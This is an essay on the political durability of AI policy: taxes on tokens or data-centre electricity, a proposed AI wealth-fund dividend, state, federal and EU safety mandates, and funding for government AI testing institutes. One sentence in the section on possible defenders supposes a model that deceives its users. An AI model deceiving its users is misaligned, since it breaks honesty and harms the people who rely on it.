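| Electricity tax at Virginia's rate | Less than one cent | About $50 |

The electricity row assumes 0.34 watt-hours per 750 tokens, based on the top of Bornstein and Bedi's range of per-query estimates. Agents may use more or less energy per token, but the tax would still be tiny compared with the firm's bill.

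At its peak, Canada's charge added C$8.81, or about US$6.40, to a 50-litre tank of petrol. The subscriber's 45 cents a month is about 7% of the charge on one tank. A driver who filled up weekly paid roughly US$28 a month. A token tax would have to exceed $60 per million tokens to cost this subscriber as much.

That comparison holds only for people who use AI to chat. Someone whose personal agent used 5 million tokens a day would owe $150 a month, far more than the Canadian driver. A fixed tax would also grow heavier as AI became cheaper. If the price of a million tokens fell from $2 to 20 cents, a $1 tax would be five times the price. Inflation eroded the American fuel economy fine, but this tax would become more burdensome each year until someone campaigned against it. A percentage tax avoids that problem because it falls with the price.

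Companies might not pass on the whole tax. A firm that sells a $20 subscription might absorb 45 cents rather than change a round price. It can't bill people who use the free version, so it might tighten their usage limits instead. Business customers have more ways to avoid the tax. The software firm could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers, which a tax on tokens sold to customers would miss. The customers with the largest tax bills would therefore have the most reason to avoid the tax, and often the best means.

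### What favours survival and what doesn't

Politicians would find it hard to campaign against a tax that ordinary users can't see, such as a fraction of a cent on a chatbot's electricity. An AI tax also needs no new agency that a later government could close, since companies already file tax returns and tax authorities already audit them. If the revenue pays for something voters use, a government that repeals the tax has to find the money elsewhere, which helped protect Sweden's carbon tax.

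Having few payers is less of an advantage than it looks, because a handful of companies can easily organise against a tax. Australia's parliament repealed a carbon price even though only large emitters paid it. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that corporate lobbying is associated with lower effective tax rates, and they expect AI companies to seek exemptions, credits and narrow definitions. Narrow definitions are a particular risk because AI has no settled definition, so a company could relabel a product to avoid the tax. AI companies are probably more likely to weaken a tax in these ways than to get it repealed.

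Whether companies relocate depends on the kind of tax and the rate. They can't avoid a tax on tokens sold to American customers by moving their servers abroad, but they can avoid an electricity tax by moving their data centres to a place without one. The economists Hebous and Vernon-Lin have proposed an electricity tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times Virginia's rate. Uptime Institute's example data centre would then owe about $41 million a year instead of $8.7 million. Bornstein and Bedi object that such a tax would encourage companies to move and would penalise data centres that run on clean energy. At Virginia's rate, companies still receive more from the state's exemption than they pay in the new tax, so they have little reason to leave. The low rate makes the tax more likely to last, but it also gives companies little reason to change how they train or run their models.

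### An easier tax to pass, and to repeal

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to end debate. Budget reconciliation bills, which change federal spending or revenue, are an exception. The law limits debate on them, so they can pass with 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxes over other kinds of AI regulation, because a divided Congress could pass a tax when it couldn't pass a safety standard.

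Reconciliation also makes a tax easier to remove. Biden's Inflation Reduction Act passed the Senate 51 to 50 through reconciliation in 2022, and the 2025 act that cut back its subsidies also passed through reconciliation by the same margin. Congress could remove a Democratic AI tax the same way after the next change of government. A safety standard passed with 60 votes would be harder to repeal, though Congress could still use reconciliation to set its fines to zero, as it did for fuel economy standards.

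A tax that raises a lot of money has some protection from repeal. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, a reconciliation bill can't add to deficits beyond the years that the budget covers, usually ten. Senators who want to use such a bill to abolish a large tax permanently therefore have to find replacement revenue or spending cuts. The protection is imperfect, because in 2025 the Senate majority treated the extension of expiring tax cuts as costing nothing.

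The Byrd rule also removes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. It would almost certainly remove a requirement to test models before release, and it might remove Sanders's requirement that companies separate their AI businesses from their other operations. Reconciliation therefore suits a plain revenue tax much better than one designed around safety.

Reconciliation doesn't get around the president's veto either, and Trump remains in office until January 2029. His interest in public stakes suggests he might sign some version of a wealth fund, though probably not one that gives the public half the votes.

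### Would a dividend create defenders?

Many households never noticed Canada's carbon rebate, and it won few defenders. An AI dividend might do better, because few people would face an obvious charge to weigh against it, and it could be paid as a single yearly sum with a clear name.

Alaska comes closer to this model. The state has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and because they have to apply for it, they almost certainly notice it. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* cites Alaska's fund, which holds over $89 billion and paid $1,000 per resident in 2025, as a precedent for the Sanders bill.

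Alaskans have defended their dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed spending the fund's earnings on state government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half to help close a budget gap, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship promising to restore it. But he couldn't persuade the legislature to keep paying the full amount. The state constitution protects the fund's capital, but the Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that lawmakers decide each year how much to pay out. The dividend has lasted more than forty years, but the 2025 payment was the same dollar amount as the first one in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much.

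Sen. Bernie Sanders's dividend would have the same weakness, because Congress would have to appropriate the money each year. It would also be hard to fund. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* proposes paying out 5% of the fund a year, or $350 billion. A dividend of about $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million Americans would use up that money, leaving almost nothing for the housing, education and health care that the fund is also supposed to support.

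The fund couldn't sell its shares, so its money would have to come from the AI companies' dividends. If the companies paid every shareholder equally, they would have to distribute about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies are not yet profitable, so people could wait years for a first payment. Until then, they would have no more to defend than the future car buyers who lost the American electric vehicle credit.

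If the payments did arrive, recipients would have a reason to want AI companies to earn more. Sanders's proposed board could vote against releasing a dangerous but profitable model, but each such vote might reduce the next year's payment. Presidents would nominate the board's members from a list supplied by Congress, so both the president and Congress would hear from voters who wanted larger payments.

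## Which AI safety mandates have held so far, and which have been weakened?

Most of the safety duties that governments have drafted for AI companies since 2022 have been dropped, replaced or delayed. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Canada's AI bill lapsed, Colorado replaced its AI law before it took effect, and the European Union postponed the broadest part of its AI Act. The rules that have held best apply only to developers of the most capable models and mainly require them to publish safety plans and report accidents.

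The record is short and covers few cases. The oldest statute in the table dates from 2024, and only Biden's order has been through a full change of party control.

| Measure | Legal form | Who must comply | Fate as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Executive order | Developers of very large models, for the reporting duty | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
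| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, June 2022 | Bill | Businesses that build or run "high-impact" systems | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Colorado AI Act, May 2024 | State statute | Developers and business users of AI in hiring, lending, housing and similar decisions | The state delayed it, then replaced it before it took effect; a lighter law starts on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | EU regulation | Suppliers and users of AI in similar decisions, and in regulated products | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
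| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU regulation | Companies that supply the models | In force since August 2025; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | State statute | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026, with no rollback so far |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | State statute | Large frontier developers | The governor had it softened; it starts on 1 January 2027 |

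### An order that one signature could end

Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and had to share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order. He needed no vote, public comment or court ruling, whereas an agency needs months of rule-making to loosen a fuel economy standard.

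The government's AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. In June 2025 the new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and put more weight on competitiveness and national security.

Trump's officials later returned to testing models themselves. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, links the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities. Until then, he writes, the administration had mostly dismissed such risks and focused on overriding state safety laws. The federal government was soon "sort of" regulating model releases, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that in June Trump signed an order setting up voluntary evaluations and early government access to frontier models.

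By December, a White House team called the Super Intelligence Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as the administration's existing practice.

Federal testing therefore returned under Trump, about 17 months after he revoked it. Alarm about one model seems to have done more to restore it than any election. But the new arrangement also rests on executive power, so the next president could end it as easily as Trump ended Biden's.

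### Laws for ordinary businesses

The Canadian bill never became law. It would have put duties on businesses responsible for "high-impact" AI systems and left most of the details to later regulations. Parliament had been considering it for two and a half years when Justin Trudeau suspended the session on 6 January 2025, the day he announced his resignation. The suspension ended all unfinished bills. Mark Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation.

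Colorado's original act became law but never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 despite "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group. The state postponed the start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and then repealed the act about six weeks before that date.

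Colorado's new AI law drops the duties that were meant to prevent harm. The old act required impact assessments and risk-management programmes, and the new one requires neither, according to a comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. People keep some rights after a decision goes against them. According to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a company must tell people when it uses AI in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain it in plain language within 30 days and let them ask for human review.

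Only the state can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies get 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was deliberate or repeated. A rejected job applicant can still challenge the decision, but the law no longer requires the employer to check its AI system for bias before using it.

A lawsuit may have hastened the repeal. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the act, and the federal government joined the case on 24 April 2026. The Justice Department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that three days later a judge suspended enforcement until the court could rule on xAI's request to block the act. Colorado's attorney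 general had joined the request to suspend the court's deadlines. Polis signed the replacement 17 days after the judge's order.

The lawsuit can't fully explain why Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act, because legislators had already tried and failed to amend the act in 2025. Democratic leaders of both chambers sponsored the replacement, which had broad support in both parties, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.

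### Laws for frontier developers

California's SB 53 came out of the defeat of SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have exposed developers to lawsuits by the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Legislators in several states then moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a plan.

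New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul, who is a Democrat, as are the leaders of both chambers, proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, according to Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline*.

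The two sides compromised in December. New York dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, but it kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Legislators wrote the changes into law in March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech, before any company had to comply.

Illinois has since gone further than either state. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in 2026, requires an independent audit every year.

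### The EU wrote both kinds of rule into one law

The EU's AI Act sets detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Suppliers must manage risks, check their data, keep records and allow human oversight. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. By late April the European Parliament and the member states had broadly agreed, according to The Framework (2026), a policy newsletter. The National Law Review reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied. Those first duties now start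 on 2 December 2027, and the ones for regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Suppliers have had to document these models since August 2025. Suppliers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models itself, restrict their sale and fine suppliers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could owe €300 million, far more than any single fine in California or New York.

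The EU is also a partial test of whether AI mandates survive elections. Voters elected a more right-wing Parliament in June 2024, three months after the previous Parliament approved the AI Act. The new Parliament delayed the act's duties for high-risk systems but kept its duties for general-purpose models on schedule.

### Do rules on a few large firms hold better?

Climate policy gave some reason to expect narrow mandates to last longer than broad ones. Canada's carbon price on large emitters outlasted the one on motorists, and the ozone treaty regulated a small number of chemical companies. AI mandates have so far followed the same pattern. All three broad measures, in Canada, Colorado and the EU, lapsed or lost force. Of the five narrow ones, including Illinois's, only Biden's order and the RAISE Act lapsed or were weakened. The EU's act is the best evidence, because legislators treated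 broad and narrow rules differently in the same amendment.

A broad AI rule affects banks, hospitals, landlords and employers in every legislator's district. Mancur Olson's theory predicts that thousands of businesses will find it harder to organise against a rule than a handful would, but many of these already belong to a lobby. When Colorado held a hearing on its new rules in October 2026, groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. They included the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses. Rules for frontier developers apply to almost none of those businesses. Scott Franklin, a Republican congressman, recommended a federal bill on the grounds that it covered only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer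 bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Compliance costs may explain the pattern just as well. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which several leading developers had adopted voluntarily before SB 53 required them. Colorado's original act required assessments that many businesses had never done. Governors have also rejected stricter rules on frontier developers. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul had the ban on risky releases removed. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to see what happens to a demanding rule that covers only a few firms, and Illinois's audit requirement may be one.

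Regulating only a small number of carmakers did not protect the fuel economy standards. Large companies can also try to shape the law in their favour. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges it much weaker than the leading bill in the House and warns that it could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic supports regulation more openly than most of its rivals, so the draft suggests that even a company that supports regulation may prefer a rule that costs it less.

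Connecticut may become a counterexample. In May 2026 its legislature passed a wide-ranging AI bill, 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, and the governor intended to sign it, according to The Framework (2026). But Colorado's act also passed, then ran into trouble as its start date approached. Democrats control the governments of all five states discussed here, so none of these laws has yet faced a hostile governor or legislature, and the main threat to them has come from the federal government.

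### Washington's attempts to override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law, or a court can infer this, for example when a company can't obey both laws. A president can't override state law by executive order alone.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of that year's budget bill. The ban could have been struck under the Byrd rule, so a Senate committee rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill, including the clause that set fuel economy fines to zero.

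State AI laws had defenders that the fuel economy fines lacked. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the proposed ban on these laws, as did attorneys general from both parties. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican senator who led the effort to remove the ban, represents Tennessee, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Many of these defenders cared about children, artists or the powers of their own states. SB 53 was not yet law, and a narrower override that spared laws on children and artists might have met much less resistance.

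Supporters of preemption then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill and failed again. The act that passed deals with how the military and intelligence agencies use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off part of the broadband money for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

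The order could not cancel a state law by itself. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the Commerce Department must first identify a law and refer it, the Justice Department must sue, and a court must grant an injunction. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another approach, proposing a policy statement under which federal law would override an act like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to do this. By the end of November no court had ruled on the FTC's theory.

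The federal campaign has not yet overturned a state AI law in court. Its clearest effect has been in Colorado, which had its own reasons to retreat. Other states kept legislating, and Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms.

Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress have become much less sweeping:

- In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could displace three state laws on frontier developers.
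- In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft. Its override covered only new state duties on developers, in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* explains. States would also keep their rules on children and on how businesses use AI.
- In November Trahan proposed a floor. States could keep or pass stricter laws, and only weaker ones would give way.

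### Is one national standard better?

Supporters of a national standard point out that a developer sells the same model in every state. Fifty sets of reporting deadlines and audit rules would add cost without necessarily adding safety, and small companies would struggle most with the paperwork. The federal government also has classified intelligence and testing staff that no state can match. And when developers follow a California rule everywhere, people in Texas live under a policy they had no vote on.

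A federal law could also be stronger than the state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the laws in California and New York. The draft counted catastrophes that build up over several incidents, so two cyberattacks that each did $600 million of damage could presumably count together, although neither would reach California's $1 billion threshold alone. It also made some events reportable before anyone was hurt. A federal standard that passed with 60 Senate votes would be harder to repeal than a state law, which a legislature can replace in a few weeks.

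Opponents mostly object to preemption rather than to federal rules. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier safety, but thinks its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the draft would do good. In a report that ArcaMax carried, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

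The climate record suggests that AI protections are more likely to survive if federal law sets a floor and leaves state rules in force. A hostile federal government was able to undo California's vehicle rules as well as the national ones, because the state rules depended on federal permission. If federal AI law became the only law, a president could weaken protection across the country by not enforcing it. Under a floor, the attorneys general of California and Illinois could still enforce their states' rules.

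Under a floor, though, companies would still face different rules in different states, which would give them less reason to support the bill. A floor could also lead to years of litigation over which laws count as "more protective". For example, if a federal law required government testing and Illinois required private audits, a developer could argue that the federal test was stricter and therefore preempted Illinois's audits.

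### The three federal bills of late 2026

Three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues write in Transformer that none would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who tests the models and whether companies need permission to release them.

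| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | Not required, but the government can block a model | Required | Models must meet federal standards, and the commerce secretary can block a release |
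| Binding federal safety standards | No | Release depends on approval | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills. It would let CAISI require developers to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Maloy's support makes it the only bipartisan bill of the three. Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, though the two were still talking.

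None of the three is close to passing. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

If one did become law, its design would affect how a hostile government could weaken it. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval to release a model, so if a president left the regulator without staff, approvals would stop and the industry would want the regulator's funding restored. Officials could still weaken this system by approving everything. Under the FRONTIER Act, neglect would help developers, because an idle regulator would not block them. A later administration could lower the SAFE AI Act's standards, just as it could lower the fuel economy standards.

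Timing could be a bigger problem for the SAFE AI Act. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the act's duties would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those duties would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. That president would inherit rules that companies had barely begun to follow, and could find it easiest to postpone them, as Colorado and the EU did when their start dates approached.

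## Can public spending build a constituency for AI safety?

Public spending on AI safety has won few defenders, mainly because there has been so little of it. The US government's main AI testing body gets about $10 million a year, and AI companies and investors spent almost eight times as much on the 2026 congressional elections. The testing body and its British counterpart have both survived a change of ruling party, but mostly because the new governments found a use for them. Requiring developers to hire outside auditors would probably create organised defenders sooner than grants would, though the auditors might defend a weak rule as readily as a strong one.

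### Who would play the part of the solar installers?

Germany's solar industry employed more than 110,000 people in 2011, a year before it fought off the deepest tariff cuts. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the AI safety field, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worldwide worked in it full time, including some at AI companies. OpenAI employs several times that many people.

A looser definition gives a bigger figure. A 2024 UK government study counted 524 British firms that sold AI assurance, meaning services that check whether an AI system is safe, fair or legally compliant. They employed about 12,500 people, but only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance, and for a large consultancy this work is a sideline.

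| Possible defenders | What they would lose if the policy ended | Why they might not fight for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluators | Contracts and early access to models | They depend on developers for that access |
| Auditors and consultants | Yearly fees | They sell other services to the same clients |
| Insurers | Premiums, if developers must buy cover | They can decline to insure AI at all |
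| Security firms | Sales of protection and testing | They also sell more when AI helps hackers |
| University laboratories | Grants | They can move to another topic |
| Government institutes | Jobs and budgets | Civil servants can't campaign |

Insurers, accounting firms and security firms belong to large industries, but AI safety is at most a small part of their business. Security firms would gain from a rule requiring developers to protect their models from theft. It is less clear why they would care about a model that deceives its users.

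Some organisations also follow the government's lead rather than resist it. In February 2025, as the US government turned against AI regulation, the non-profit Responsible AI Institute announced that it would step back from policy advocacy and build risk-management tools for its corporate members, according to Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*. Its members still needed help with AI risk, so the institute had work whether or not the rules survived.

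### The American institute: same budget, third name

The US AI Safety Institute began under Joe Biden in 2023. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. Its budget has barely changed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, under Biden, and the same amount for 2026, under Trump. The 2026 amount was less than a fifth of the $55 million that its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), received for AI work that year, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for more.

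The centre has been much less stable than one would expect from its budget. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in since then.

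The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and by August members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could suppress or soften the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more money.

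So the centre is still funded, but it has become a weaker source of public information. This also makes it harder to defend. Researchers, journalists and smaller companies could have come to rely on its reports, but it now reports only to the White House.

### The British institute: a bigger budget and a narrower name

Britain's AI Safety Institute started under a Conservative government in 2023. Labour, which won power in July 2024, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In its announcement, the government said the institute's work would stay the same, but Politico noticed that new wording on the institute's website echoed a recent speech in which US vice-president JD Vance mocked "hand-wringing about safety".

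The funding continued, though ministers planned no growth. The UK's science and technology department budgeted £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year until 2029/30 to "maintain current operations" (DSIT, 2025). With inflation at 2%, £60 million in 2029/30 would buy about 6% less than in 2026/27.

A year later the government, now under Andy Burnham, went well beyond that plan by promising the institute another £120 million and putting £100 million into a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the £120 million covers the three years to 2029/30, it raises the institute's annual budget by two-thirds. In September the government had made Jade Leung the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*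 (2026).

There is little sign of a constituency behind these decisions. The more obvious cause is that OpenAI and Anthropic models had caused security incidents during testing, which put governments under pressure to respond. Washington's return to model testing also followed alarm over Anthropic's Mythos. The British institute's new name may have helped too, because it gives police, defence and intelligence officials a reason to value the institute, and they have far more influence in a budget round than AI researchers do. In the October package, £415 million of the £621 million in itemised spending went to four security programmes, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026).

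Funding that depends on alarm about AI is unreliable, though. If a few years pass without a new scare, the institute will need people with a reason to defend its budget. Its grants to outside researchers could create such supporters, but the Challenge Fund it launched in 2025 had only £5 million, in awards of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum award, and researchers have no payment left to defend once their project ends.

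### What Congress has offered

The main American proposal would write the testing centre into law, so that a president could no longer abolish it by reorganising the Commerce Department. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but a separate appropriations law would have to provide the money each year.

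Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Trump's own budget request for 2027 is higher than the amount in the bill. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that it would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, partly to test models for cyber, chemical and biological threats and to analyse Chinese models. In July Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reports.

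The committee also voted 29 to 0 to make permanent the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives university researchers and students access to the computing power and data that large companies have. It backed voluntary schemes for tracking AI flaws and documenting models. None of these bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The rest of NIST's budget shows how a constituency can protect a programme. The administration asked Congress to end a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers through centres in every state, and House appropriators restored all of it. The administration also asked for a $115 million cut to NIST's laboratories, whose budget includes the AI centre, and the House version cuts slightly more. The AI centre's requested increase therefore has to come out of a shrinking total. The manufacturing programme has clients in nearly every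 member's district, while the AI centre works with a few companies, most of them in California. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole. Its summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives no separate figure for the centre.

A tax credit for safety research would probably build the wrong constituency. AI developers do much of that research themselves, so they would collect most of the money. They could also relabel ordinary work as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. American companies can already deduct all their domestic research costs in the year they spend the money, whether or not the research concerns safety.

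### When the money goes to the firms being regulated

OpenAI is among those asking for a better-funded testing centre. In June 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to spend more on testing AI and to reject any requirement that developers get approval before releasing a model, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Miami Herald, that the company wanted the Commerce Department to hire scientists with expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons.

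This is a sensible position for a developer, since taxpayers pay for the testing and the company would pay for any delay. It also makes the centre's budget safer, because the industry with the most money in the debate isn't trying to cut it. But it means that spending can win support as a substitute for a mandate. A mandate needs competent testers, so money spent now would help enforce one later, but it isn't clear that OpenAI would still support the funding once the centre could block a release.

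The British biosecurity lab goes further. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide it with up to £200 million in resources, twice the government's contribution. These could be cash, computing time or access to models. A later minister who wanted to regulate the two companies strictly would have to consider what the lab would lose if they withdrew their support.

Most public money for AI has little to do with safety. In July 2026 the US government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, even though total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The pledge is 500 times the testing centre's annual budget. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the administration to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid, according to PYMNTS. If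 the whole cost of a $10 billion data centre qualified, its owner would receive a $3.5 billion credit.

Subsidies like these could create industries with a stake in government support, just as the theory of clean energy subsidies predicts. Data centre owners, chipmakers and construction unions would defend the subsidies, and a safety rule that slowed the building of larger models would threaten their income.

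Data centre tax exemptions are the best test of how durable such subsidies are, and they are losing support. Many US states don't charge sales tax on the servers and cooling equipment that data centres buy. Faivre and Cen report that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit these incentives or attach conditions to them. Ohio's legislature had already voted in 2025 to end its exemption, but Governor Mike DeWine vetoed that part of the budget. Georgia's governor vetoed a two-year suspension in 2024.

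Few residents notice tax that a state doesn't collect, but many notice electricity prices. AEP Ohio, a utility, told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Ohio's regulator has since made large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Without this rule, other customers could have to pay for power lines that nobody needed.

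Data centre owners are rich and well organised, and they have kept most of their subsidies. Virginia's exemption survived the 2026 budget fight. A state that wants to save money will find it easier to refuse the next project than to tax existing ones, which is how Britain and Ontario treated renewable energy. Even so, within about two years the subsidies have become a liability for politicians in several states, despite their powerful recipients, because the cost reached voters through their power bills.

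### Would required audits create defenders faster than grants?

A laboratory receives a grant once, from a budget that politicians can cut every year. A law requiring outside audits makes developers pay auditors every year, and politicians can't end those payments by cutting a budget. Illinois's yearly audit and the White House's December deadline for hiring outside auditors should both give auditors paying clients within months.

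The resulting industry would still be small. If 12 frontier developers each spent $5 million a year on audits, the total would be $60 million, six times the budget of the federal testing centre. At $300,000 per employee, including overheads, that would support about 200 jobs. But a few firms with 200 employees, all dependent on one law for their income, would have a much stronger reason to hire a lobbyist than 25 university teams with expiring grants.

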